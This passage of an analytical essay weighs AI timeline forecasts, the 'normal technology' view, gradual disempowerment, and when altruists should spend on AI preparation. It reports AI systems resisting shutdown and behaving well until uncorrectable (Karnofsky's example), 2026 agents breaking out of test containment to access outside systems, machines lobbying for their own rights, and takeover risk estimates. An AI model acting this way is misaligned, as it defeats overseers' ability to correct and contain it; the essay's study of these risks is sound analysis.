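In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The August update changed little. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

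There are good reasons to be cautious about these dates. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was below 4% under even their most aggressive model. They were not sure why the model had failed, and they warned that they had written the update quickly. When they kept only the model's runs that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027, while one of their simpler methods gave mid-2028.

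A calculation from their August update shows how sensitive such dates are to the assumptions behind them. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If the gain doubles every ten months instead, the date is early 2030. If it doubles every five months but AI made coding only 1.2 times as fast in August, the date is about May 2029.

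In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people have overreacted. He advises against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027, as well as plans that need more time than that. He also reports that Paul Christiano, whose 2014 essays helped start the argument, now expects very rapid progress very soon and wants a pause.

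### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think that the economic and social effects will take decades even if the research goes quickly. They separate four stages:

- Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation turns the methods into useful products.
- Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product.
- Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption spreads, sometimes with changes to organisations, customs and laws.

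Nearly all the evidence above concerns invention, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if invention became arbitrarily fast. They count electricity as a "normal" technology, so the word doesn't mean unimportant, and electrification is their main historical example. For almost 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganised the work, and changed how they hired and trained people.

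Safety concerns further slow the development and adoption of AI. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis. Errors like this are hard to find before a system is in use, and hospitals have good reason to move slowly after such a failure. Learning can also be slow when practice is dangerous. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades of gradually harder tests on real roads.

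This argument is strong for hospitals, courts and factories, but weaker where AI can do the adapting. A factory owner in 1900 had to rebuild the factory to benefit from an electric motor, whereas an AI system that can use email and office software could take over a clerk's work with little reorganisation. A new firm can also build itself around AI from the start and take customers from firms that are slow to change. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI has to learn it separately in each place. They also expect people to move into work that machines don't yet do. Their reply fits current systems well, but it would fit less well if machines learned new work faster than people did, as the more ambitious definitions of AGI imply they would.

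Their view that AI will spread slowly is also much more reassuring about jobs than about accidents or misuse. They expect risks to come mainly from deployment, and mass unemployment does require employers to adopt AI widely. But a company that uses an unreleased model for its own research has already deployed it, and an accident could begin there. AI agents were involved in several high-profile hacks in 2026, and a hack can hurt a hospital that has never bought an AI product.

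### Evidence from adoption so far

The early figures fit the normal-technology view quite well. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by less than one percentage point. Surveys that count users, or firms that use AI at all, don't measure how much they use it. A firm where one person summarises a weekly report with AI counts as much as a firm that has automated a whole department.

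Spending is a better guide to intensity, because people rarely keep paying for something they don't use. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, or about 15-fold over two years. When he wrote in 2026, it was growing at an annual rate of eightfold. Revenue would be unlikely to grow this fast if businesses were only beginning to try AI. But it started from a small base, and much of it could come from a few uses, such as programming, while most of the economy changes little. Even the AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid progress in AI, expects Anthropic's revenue growth to slow from about tenfold a year.

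Employment figures are harder to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI has already caused substantial job losses among copywriters and translators, but consider these occupations exceptional. A fall in hiring among programmers or recent graduates wouldn't by itself show that AI job losses were spreading. The on-screen jobs that AI can do are often ones people can do from home, so a change in how firms hire remote staff would affect many of the same workers. A weak labour market also tends to hurt new graduates first. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare similar jobs that differ in how much of the work AI can do.

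So far, invention has gone faster than most forecasters expected, but there is little evidence of an abrupt change in the wider economy. One could still come later, because adoption could stay modest while AI systems need constant supervision, then rise quickly once they don't.

### How much probability the argument needs

Readers can use the argument without settling these disagreements. Suppose a dollar spent preparing for an abrupt transition does 100 units of good if one comes soon and nothing otherwise, while a dollar spent on another cause reliably does 5. Preparing does more expected good if the probability of an abrupt transition soon is above 5 ÷ 100, or 5%.

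The probability of an abrupt transition soon is the chance that human-level AI comes soon, multiplied by the chance that the change is abrupt if it does. If the first is 20%, the experts' figure for 2039, the second has to be above 25% for the product to exceed 5%. Someone who finds the normal-technology view persuasive might put the second at 10%. The product would then be 2%, and preparing would have to do at least 250 units of good per dollar in the abrupt case. The threshold may differ between kinds of harm, because an accident can happen quickly without wide adoption.

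But the good that a dollar does also depends on how much time it has to work. Imagine a programme that trains government specialists and takes five years to produce any. These figures are invented:

| The transition | Probability | Good done per dollar | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, in 2 years | 20% | 5 | 1 |
| Abrupt, in 10 years | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| Much later, or gradual | 60% | 5 | 3 |

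The programme produces 14 units of expected good per dollar, compared with 10 for another cause. If new evidence moved 15 percentage points from the second row to the first, an abrupt transition would be just as likely but would come sooner. The programme's expected good would then fall to about 7 units per dollar, making the other cause the better choice. A project that could finish within a year, such as an emergency plan for shutting down a dangerous system, would keep much more of its value. A donor who believes the November forecasts therefore has more reason to worry about AI but less reason to fund slow projects.

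## Whether the transition would go badly unless it is managed

According to premise 2, society will not cope with human-level AI unless it prepares, and preparation can help. Someone who rejects either claim could expect human-level AI soon and still see no reason to prepare for it.

### What management is worth

Let p₀ be the probability of a bad outcome if nobody makes a deliberate effort to avoid it, p₁ the probability if people do make the effort, and L the loss if the bad outcome happens. Then:

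value of management = (p₀ − p₁) × L

Suppose the loss is 1,000 units. The other figures are invented too:

| Situation | Risk without effort | Risk with effort | Value of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things go well anyway | 1% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Effort makes a difference | 40% | 20% | 200 |
| Almost nothing helps | 95% | 94.5% | 5 |

Effort halves the risk in both of the first two rows, but it is worth 40 times as much in the second, where there is more risk to remove. It has the same low value in the first and last rows, so an extreme optimist and an extreme pessimist can agree that preparing is a waste of money. Someone who thinks the three rows are equally likely should value the effort at their average, 70 units. Even someone very unsure whether AI is dangerous can therefore have good reason to prepare.

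Management also has downsides. If a safety rule delays a new cancer treatment by a year, some patients will die who would have lived. In the second row, a policy that did more than 200 units of damage through such delays would be worse than no policy.

Each kind of harm also needs its own figures. A fall in wages might be very likely but fairly easy to compensate for, while a takeover by AI might be much less likely, far worse and harder to prevent.

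### Faster growth, lower wages and new values

In *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, Christiano (2014) thought human-level AI had more than a one-in-five chance of arriving in his lifetime. He expected its most important effects to be accelerating growth, falling wages, and a future no longer shaped by human values alone.

Christiano thought growth would probably become at least ten times as fast, partly because AI could do research. Suppose a year of research halves the cost of running an AI researcher. The same budget then pays for twice as many of them, so the next halving takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. At that rate, progress would become infinitely fast within two years. Christiano didn't believe that literally, because research eventually runs into diminishing returns, but he expected those to set in only far beyond human level.

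Growth could also speed up without any new inventions. It takes about 20 years to raise a worker, but factories could build robots, and robots could build more factories, until they ran short of materials or energy. Christiano also found some support in history, since the time the economy took to double fell from more than 1,500 years around 10,000 years ago to about 150 years in the seventeenth century and about 15 years in the twentieth. But growth has not kept accelerating in recent decades, and he concluded only that much faster growth shouldn't surprise anyone.

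The danger of faster growth, as with any abrupt transition, is that laws and institutions won't keep up. The growth itself isn't harmful, and Christiano expected it to make people better off.

Christiano considered the fall in wages the most robust of his predictions, although he was describing a world in which machines can do everything people can, not the near future. Robin Hanson's model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* shows why wages might rise first. Machines initially take over a few tasks and make people more productive at the rest. For example, a translator who uses AI for first drafts might handle four times as many documents, and her work may become more valuable. But once the AI can also correct the drafts, she has to compete with it on price, and the cost of running it keeps falling. In Hanson's model, wages can eventually fall as fast as computer prices.

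*The Intelligence Curse* cites modelling by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse as machines take over nearly every task. In another of their scenarios, automation advances quickly and then stalls with some tasks still left to people, and wages fall sharply but later recover. The long-run result depends heavily on whether any tasks remain that machines can't do. If none do, competition from ever cheaper machines could push wages below what a person needs to live on.

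Lower wages don't have to make people poorer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers get 60 and owners of capital get 40. AI then raises output to 1,000, but workers' share falls to 5%. Total wages fall from 60 to 50 units, while income from capital rises from 40 to 950. A 10% tax on that income would raise 95 units, more than the 60 that workers used to earn in total. Without the tax, people who own no capital would be worse off, even though the economy would produce ten times as much.

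The third prediction was the most speculative. Christiano thought there was reason for optimism because only people were steering the future towards goals. Asteroids and earthquakes affect the future without aiming at anything. A company such as PepsiCo has goals, but it consists of people and the law requires it to serve other people. If machines ran companies, they might pursue profit even where no human owner would want them to. Human managers would struggle to keep up, because if 7 billion people tried to oversee 7 trillion artificial workers, each would have 1,000 to watch, and many of those workers would be better planners than their manager. He also suspected that most people wouldn't try very hard to prevent this, and that some machines would argue persuasively for their own rights.

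Christiano thought the first two changes would probably be good overall, and that governments were unlikely to stop them because doing so would leave living people much worse off. He expected the third to be harmful and more important in the long run, but preventable with less loss of AI's benefits. In the formula, it has a large L and a large gap between p₀ and p₁. *Three impacts of machine intelligence* therefore gives a reason to manage who or what makes decisions, rather than to resist automation as a whole.

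### When institutions stop needing people

The tax in the example above works only if a government wants to collect it and give the money away. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that governments may lose their reason to do so, and compares them to states that live off oil or minerals. A government that depends on taxing wages loses revenue if its people are sick or badly educated, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to pay for hospitals and schools. But a government funded by oil can neglect its people and stay rich. If most income came from data centres instead of work, every government might be in that position.

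Norway is an exception. It has a large oil income and a generous welfare state, probably in part because it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. This suggests that strong institutions can resist the incentive if they exist before the money arrives, and that managing the transition to human-level AI could therefore help. But even an oil-rich dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines did those jobs too, people would lose a protection that they have even in oil states.

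Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning beyond governments. Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly just by being needed for their work and thought.
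3. If machines do that work instead, both kinds of influence weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads from one institution to another. A rich company can influence the law, for example, and the new law can make it richer.
6. If all of them drift together, people could lose their influence permanently, and in the end might not even be able to secure what they need to survive.

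AI could do harm without seeking power, while doing just what its owner wants. The owner of a website that earns money from attention already has a reason to publish stories that make readers angry. With AI, the owner could tailor stories to each reader and learn which ones keep that reader on the page longest.

The second claim is the hardest to test, because no society has ever managed without human work. Pensioners are partial evidence against it. Rich countries spend a great deal on people who have stopped working, partly because pensioners vote and partly because workers expect to retire. Votes can evidently protect people whose work nobody needs. But pensioners live in societies where most adults still work or have worked, and it's unclear how long votes would protect people if the government needed nobody's taxes, labour or military service.

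*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that people would stop earning wages, but objects that some would still own assets that bring in a large income, which very capable AI could invest for them. This is a good reply to the claim that *everyone* would lose economic power, but it applies less to the majority who own little. Owners would also still depend on courts and governments to enforce their property rights, and their investments might grow more slowly than the economy if most of the growth came from new companies that outsiders couldn't buy shares in.

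If everyone had a loyal AI adviser, ordinary people might also notice sooner that they were losing influence, and organise against it. But good individual advice doesn't always lead to a good collective result. Each business owner's adviser might correctly tell her that she will go bankrupt unless she replaces her staff, because her competitors are replacing theirs. The owners might all prefer an agreement to go more slowly, but someone would have to negotiate and enforce it.

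### Loss of control and misuse

Loss of control could happen much faster than gradual disempowerment. In Karnofsky's example, a system with an unintended goal avoids being switched off. Systems with many other goals might do the same, because continuing to run and gaining resources usually help a system achieve its goal. They might also behave well until people could no longer correct them. This is plausible but not inevitable. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that he had seen no compelling argument that this would happen by default. Companies were training models on tasks that lasted a week at most, so he thought models were more likely to learn to grab short-term rewards than to form ambitious long-term plans.

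Misuse could cause harm without any such mistake. AI could give a small group skills that it would otherwise have to recruit, and the danger is much greater when people intend harm. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *#72 – Toby Ord on the precipice*, discussed how intent affects the risk from disease with Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. He put the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction within a century at about 1 in 30, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a natural one. His main reason was that natural selection favours germs that spread, and killing the host often doesn't help them do so, while a weapons programme or a murderous cult would be trying to kill. These are one person's estimates, but the reasoning applies to any technology that lets more people design a weapon.

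In several incidents in 2026, AI agents at leading laboratories accessed outside computer systems without authorisation, during tests or training that should have kept them contained. The companies had strong reasons to prevent this and some of the best engineers in the world, but they still failed. The incidents are evidence against the idea that a company's self-interest is enough to keep its systems under control.

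These intrusions are much weaker evidence of harm to society as a whole. An agent can break into a computer because doing so helps with its assigned task, without any lasting wish for power. People discovered the intrusions and intervened, and no essential service collapsed. A catastrophe would require an agent that could also survive attempts to remove it, or do enormous damage before anyone noticed. The incidents also provide almost no evidence about wages or the concentration of wealth.

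### The case that society will cope

Technology has a very good record. Most people once worked on farms. Machines eliminated nearly all of those jobs in rich countries, but the farmworkers' descendants moved into other work and became far richer, healthier and better educated. Many people along the way predicted permanent mass unemployment, and so far they have been wrong. Dangerous machines have also become safer as engineers learned from accidents such as boiler explosions and plane crashes.

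AI companies have commercial reasons to continue this record. Few customers would pay for an agent that deletes their files or claims to have finished work that it hasn't done. A system is useful mostly because it does what people ask, so a company that cares only about profit will still do a lot of safety research. Shah expects that, if companies devote enough computing power to safety, AI will speed up that research about as much as it speeds up other AI research, because the two involve similar work.

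Staff at AI Impacts explored this view in interviews with five relatively optimistic researchers: Christiano, Shah, Hanson, Adam Gleave and Ernest Davis. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, found that none seemed to expect a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Shah was optimistic mainly because gradual progress gives people a chance to correct systems as they go. He expected AI to fail in small ways before it could fail in ways that threatened human survival, and he expected researchers to learn from the small failures instead of covering them up. He put the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe at about 90% even without extra help from longtermists. That figure covered only the risk from AI systems that pursue goals of their own, not misuse or structural harm. If progress came in a sudden jump, he put the chance of disaster at about 70%, though with much less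 confidence.

Hanson was more sceptical. He thought human-level AI was probably centuries away, and that perhaps a hundred people should study the problem while everyone else waited for a concrete design to work on. Gleave expected researchers to take safety more seriously as the danger came closer, but complained that the field was almost obsessed with flashy results. He said AI researchers lacked the culture of building reliable systems that aircraft engineers had.

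AI Impacts sought these people out because they were optimistic, so the interviews show why some experts were hopeful but not how common that hope was. Bergal also noticed that many of their reasons weren't technical. Economists or sociologists might be better than computer scientists at judging whether companies will fix a fault properly or just hide it, because that depends on how institutions behave.

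Two of the five have since given new estimates or opinions. In 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. More than half of the second figure came from causes other than takeover, such as war with new weapons or a permanent dystopia. Shah's views have changed less. In December 2025 he still considered catastrophic loss of control plausible but unlikely, and he expected any rapid acceleration in AI research to take years, not months. He was more worried about governance, because AI that is good at research may not be good at making policy, and he doubted that people who work on governance would be willing to rely on it.

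### Replies to the optimists

The historical record is less reassuring than it looks, because people managed the earlier transitions. Governments passed factory laws, inspected food, built sewers and introduced unemployment insurance, and workers formed unions. The record is therefore mostly evidence about p₁, the risk when people make an effort, and much less about p₀, the risk when they don't. It suggests that effort helps, but it doesn't show that the effort has to come from altruists, since voters and workers had their own reasons to demand these reforms.

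Earlier machines also left other work for people to do. A tractor can't keep accounts or teach children, so farm workers' children could become bookkeepers and teachers. Human-level AI, by definition, could do nearly all the intellectual work that displaced workers might move into. Christiano compares people with horses, which were useful alongside carriages until cars replaced them. Unlike horses, people can vote and own the machines that replace them, but the comparison is still worrying for someone with no savings.

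Commercial incentives work best on faults that customers notice, such as a lost invoice, and do little about job losses at other firms. Even a company that wants to fix a problem may be slow to do so. Shah says that changing a model to make it safer can unexpectedly make it slower, worse in some languages or worse in some other way, so a company can make only a few such changes at a time. He advises outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic, even though he believes they do care. The 2026 incidents fit that description fairly well. Companies paused some work and tightened their controls, as the optimists had predicted, but further incidents followed.

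Gradual disempowerment is also difficult to notice. If a government becomes slightly less responsive to its citizens every year, there may never be a single event that makes them act, and each year they have less power to do so. For example, workers can strike in the early years of automation, but a strike achieves little once their employer no longer needs them. People may therefore have to respond before the harm is obvious, when they have the least evidence for it.

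### How large the difference might be

Published probabilities of disaster are usually estimates of p₁, because forecasters assume that people will make some effort to prevent it. Estimating the value of management also requires p₀. Christiano put the chance that AI systems built by humans would take over at 15% (p₁), and said it would be more like 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it (p₀). If a takeover would mean a loss of 1,000 units, the effort is worth (0.50 − 0.15) × 1,000 = 350 units.

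He warned that these were rough guesses that changed from day to day, and that "no effort" has no clear meaning. Even a company that tests its chatbot before selling it is making some effort. The 350 units are also the value of everything that companies, governments and charities do together, whereas an altruist needs to know how much extra help would add. In his AI Impacts interview, Christiano guessed that loss of control reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort by longtermists could reduce this to 5%. If the whole future is worth 1,000 units, that extra effort is worth 50. Christiano was one of the optimists at the time, so being optimistic about the outcome doesn't have to mean thinking that extra help is worth little.

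Some published figures include the chance that AI arrives at all. Ord's 10% risk from AI this century came from a 50% chance of AI more intelligent than humanity and a 20% chance of losing control of the future if it is built. The relevant figure for premise 2 is 20%, because premise 1 already accounts for the chance of arrival and using 10% would count it twice.

Pessimists would calculate differently, because they may think that only a drastic measure would help. Suppose the risk is 95%, and an international treaty would reduce it to 45%. A campaign that raises the chance of a treaty by one percentage point then lowers the risk by half a percentage point (0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005), which is worth 5 units, as in the bottom row of the table. Whether the campaign is a good use of money depends on what it costs and whether anyone else would have paid for it.

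## Whether acting early can have lasting, foreseeable effects

According to version (a) of premise 5, work done now can have effects that last for a very long time. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, his 2018 talk to effective altruists in London, Ben Garfinkel argued that supporters had not shown this. He agreed that AI would very likely be among the most transformative technologies, but a technology can be extremely important without giving anyone leverage over it. Electricity, steel and the wheel also transformed the world, yet it is hard to think of anything an individual could have done early in their development to make them turn out better centuries later.

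### An Englishman in 1780

Garfinkel imagined an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for people today, and doubted that the man could have done much. The talk implies three conditions for leverage over the distant future:

- The matter could go either way.
- The result lasts.
- People can foresee whether the result will be good.

The Englishman would have struggled with all three. If he had persuaded James Watt to give up on steam engines, other engineers would probably have improved them before long. If he had opened a factory with short hours and good wages, it would probably have closed within a few generations. And he couldn't have known that burning coal would warm the climate, one of its most important long-term effects, because scientists didn't discover that carbon dioxide traps heat until the nineteenth century.

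Foresight matters as much as being able to change an outcome and having the change last. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of changing an outcome, and the change has a 10% chance of lasting. A lasting change does 100,000 units of either good or harm. Someone who judges the direction correctly 60% of the time can expect to do 0.1 × 0.1 × (60,000 − 40,000) = 200 units of net good. Someone who is right only half the time can expect to do no net good, however long the effects last.

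Some people in the 1780s found a cause with lasting effects. In 1787 twelve men in London founded a committee to abolish the slave trade, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807, although historians disagree about how much the campaign contributed. The founders could foresee that ending the trade would be good. But they weren't trying to steer industrialisation, so the example suggests that the best opportunities may lie outside the most important technology of the day.

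Garfinkel's objection doesn't affect version (b) of premise 5, which counts benefits to people now alive. The Englishman's factory would still have given its workers better lives.

### Instability, lock-in and accidents

Garfinkel looked at three reasons for working on AI. One was that AI might cause instability, because countries might go to war as they competed over it or unemployment might damage their institutions. He thought many of these worries were plausible and deserved much more research. But nobody had done enough research to know whether AI would be destabilising, and even a mid-sized war might not affect the distant future much. He admitted that this was a callous way to look at war. For version (b), the deaths would be reason enough to prevent one.

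He was more doubtful about lock-in. The major religions have lasted thousands of years, but he could find few other choices that had lasted even hundreds, and people could rarely have predicted which choices would turn out well. He thought it unlikely that anyone would make a truly irreversible decision about AI soon, even if progress was fast. Karnofsky, a supporter, also calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his own case in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, and describes his main coverage of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

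The argument from accidents rested mainly on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and essays by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In their typical story, one machine suddenly becomes far more capable than anyone else. Its owner gives it a simple goal, such as making paperclips, and it takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Garfinkel pointed out that developers usually shape a system's behaviour as its abilities grow, not afterwards. Machines can also learn things that nobody can state precisely, such as how to recognise a face, so he saw no clear reason why human preferences should be uniquely hard to learn.

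In a discussion of the talk, one reader replied that an accident could happen whether the system got its goal before or after it became capable. Another, writing about four years later, noted that Anthropic was training a chatbot by asking it to rewrite its answers to be more ethical. This supports Garfinkel's view that machines can learn from loosely stated preferences, but a system can understand what people want and still do something else.

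The effects of an accident that killed everyone would be permanent, and nearly everyone can foresee that they would be bad. So this case depends mostly on whether extra work now would make such an accident less likely.

Despite these doubts, Garfinkel thought AI was more promising than most areas, because it offered plausible ways to influence the future and very few people were working on it. He didn't think any cause had a decisive argument for it. He could set a minimum level of concern for nuclear war, since it could plausibly happen this century and it would be hard to be more than 99% sure that humanity would recover. He couldn't set a similar minimum for AI. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he still wanted much better analysis before he would feel comfortable urging people in other good causes to switch to AI.

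He also warned about "justification drift", in which people keep recommending AI work while their reasons for it change. He had done this himself, first worrying mostly about accidents and later putting more weight on instability. New reasons aren't always a bad sign, because people can learn that one danger is smaller than they thought and another is larger. But new reasons should usually change the work too. If a donor now worries more about war than about faulty software, some of their money should probably move from computer scientists to diplomats.

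### How AI could make influence last

After the talk, an audience member suggested that AI was different because it is a machine for solving problems. Garfinkel replied that people might gradually hand over responsibility to machines until they could no longer take it back. He found this fairly plausible over a very long period, but if the handover took a thousand years, he doubted that people today could do much to shape it.

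One reader suggested that AI may also be different because several kinds of AI system might work well enough to become dominant, whereas nobody could have made a triangular wheel popular. Early choices between these systems could therefore matter.

Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, described how influence could become permanent without an accident or war. He observed that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on the world today. To explain why, he started with a deliberately naive model in which whoever controls resources now also controls whatever those resources produce. In that model, someone who owned 1% of the world's wealth and reinvested all the income would own at least 1% for a very long time.

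The real world is different mainly because people are its most important resource, and nobody can own the next generation. Christiano gave four reasons why owners lose influence, and thought human-level AI could reverse each of them:

| Why owners lose influence today | How human-level AI could change this |
|---|---|
| The next generation has its own values | Owners could choose the values of new machines |
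| Most income is wages, so 1% of capital earns about 0.3% of world output | Machines do the work, so 1% of capital earns about 1% |
| Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes | Machines that share the owner's values could gain political representation |
| Owners die, and their managers have slightly different aims | A machine manager could have the same aims and run indefinitely |

Small losses add up over many generations. If each generation of heirs uses 90% of its inheritance as the original owner wanted, only about 1.5% still serves the owner's aims after 40 generations, or roughly 1,000 years. If machine successors preserved 99.9% each time, about 96% would still serve those aims after 40 generations.

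The step about taxation is probably the weakest. If machines with an owner's values had 1% of the votes as well as 1% of the wealth, there would be no particular reason to expect taxes to reduce their share. But people with little property would have good reason to deny machines the vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that if every copy of an AI had one vote, most political power would go to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. If people stayed in charge and taxed large fortunes at 2% a year, then after about 35 years a fortune's share of the world's wealth would be half what it would have been without the tax.

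Christiano also considered bad luck. If accidents destroy 1% of everything each year, the whole economy grows more slowly but everyone's share stays the same. If one owner's losses become someone else's gains, large investors can diversify so that they also hold a share of the gains. War is different, because a country with a strong army can take everything from a country without one. But the winner might then keep what it took for a very long time, so lasting influence is still possible, though conflict makes it harder to predict who will have it.

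Owners can also change their minds, or their machines might. A machine that never changed its beliefs would invest badly, so it would have to learn new facts while keeping the same aims. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a cruder way to keep aims fixed, in which a regime saves a copy of a perfectly loyal system and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. This works only if developers can make a loyal system, and if they can't, the aims that last could be ones nobody chose.

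Shares might not even stay constant, because a small lead can widen when the growth rate rises. In a toy example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, country B's economy at time t is e^(t²), and country A is one period ahead on the same path, at e^((t+1)²). The ratio of A to B is then e^(2t+1), which is about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio wouldn't change.

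Christiano called his conclusion "plausible though very far from certain". Even if he is right, persistence alone gives a donor little leverage, because one with a millionth of the world's wealth would keep only a millionth. A donor could do far more by affecting who else gains power, or what values the machines have, shortly before the shares become fixed. Christiano thought influence might shift considerably during the transition, perhaps largely to machines whose values are alien to people.

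### Spending now or saving

Even if decisions with lasting effects are coming, an altruist may do more good by saving money for someone better placed to use it. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) argued that altruists who care about the long term should generally invest their resources. At 5% a year after inflation, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Future donors may also know more. If we have a 60% chance of choosing the right project and they have an 80% chance, each dollar they spend does a third more good on average, before counting interest.

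The exception is if the present is unusually influential, meaning that a given amount spent directly now does more expected good than at other times. In MacAskill's sense, influence depends on knowledge as well as opportunity. If a hunter-gatherer's choice had decided humanity's whole future, she still wouldn't have been influential, because she couldn't have known this. In an earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he guessed that many longtermists he knew would give a probability above 30% that this is the most influential time ever.

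MacAskill thought that was much too high. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that any one of us is among the million most influential is about one in a hundred million, before looking at any evidence. To raise that to one in ten, we would need evidence about 10 million times more likely if we were among them than if we weren't. A just-significant result in a good medical trial is only about three times more likely if the treatment works than if it doesn't. MacAskill thought it more likely that people had made a mistake, partly because everyone finds their own time important. More than 2,000 years ago, for example, the Chinese philosopher Li Si told his ruler that their chance to unify the world was the one moment in 10,000 ages.

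But donors only need to compare the present with times they can pass money on to. MacAskill considered a version of the claim limited to the next 1,000 years and still thought it unlikely. The odds against this version are much less extreme, though. If each of the next ten centuries is equally likely to be the most influential, this century has a 10% chance. Evidence that is nine times as likely to appear if this century is the most influential than if it isn't would raise that to 50%.

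His other argument was historical. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, thought women and people of other religions had lesser moral standing, and knew nothing about most threats to humanity's survival. That European would have done more good by leaving his money to us. Knowledge is still improving, so people in 2200 will probably spend money better than we do. The argument holds only if they can still affect the outcome, and they could not change a decision that became irreversible in 2040.

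Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticises both arguments and finds unresolved ambiguities in MacAskill's definition of influence. MacAskill thought the strongest argument against his own view was that today's economic growth can't last. If the economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. The present period of fast growth must therefore be unusual, and people are more likely to invent a technology that decides the future when they are inventing things quickly. But this could be just as true of the next few centuries. Rapid change also makes long-term plans less reliable.

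A high risk of extinction doesn't show that acting early would have lasting effects either. If the risk were one in six in this century and every later one, humanity could expect to survive only about five more centuries, so preventing a disaster now would save much less than billions of years of civilisation. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) found that high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it under a range of assumptions. The case is stronger if the danger is temporary, as it might be with AI if people only have to get through the transition once.

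### Work to do early and work to leave for later

People can also delay some kinds of work while starting others. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, compared our view of distant threats to nearsightedness. A researcher might spend ten years making one kind of AI safe, only for companies to build a different kind or solve the problem themselves. He thought specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later. But he expected some other work to be worth more if people did it early:

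- Course setting, such as noticing that the field is working on the wrong problem, saves more if it happens before the field has spent much money.
- Self-improvement, such as training staff or making an organisation more reliable, pays off in every later year.
- Growth brings in more people and money. Ord thought an hour of early recruitment could produce a hundred hours of later work.
- Research that has to go through many stages in order may need an early start, because adding people later can't speed it up much. Ord was least sure about this one.

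The surveys he used gave median dates of 2040 and 2050 for human-level AI, then about 25 to 35 years away. He therefore recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, followed by more specific research. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was real or attract other researchers. A reader added that doing interesting research attracts researchers, while only talking about research attracts people who like to talk.

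In January 2026 an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum asked readers whether the movement had struck the right balance between growth and research. One replied that it should have put more into growth and less into research, because it still had too few talented and powerful people. That is only one opinion, and it is hard to know what the movement would have achieved otherwise. But Ord's plan depended heavily on its dates. Someone who recruited until 2024 and then switched to research would have only about three years before 2027, when the AI Futures Project predicts a superhuman AI researcher.

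### What people can leave for AI to solve

An altruist might also wait because future AI could do the work better. If an AI system does what people ask and can complete a century's research in a decade, much of today's research may prove unnecessary. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree in some cases. They see little point in investing more in manual drug discovery if AI will soon do it much faster, and they think most preparation for nanotechnology can wait.

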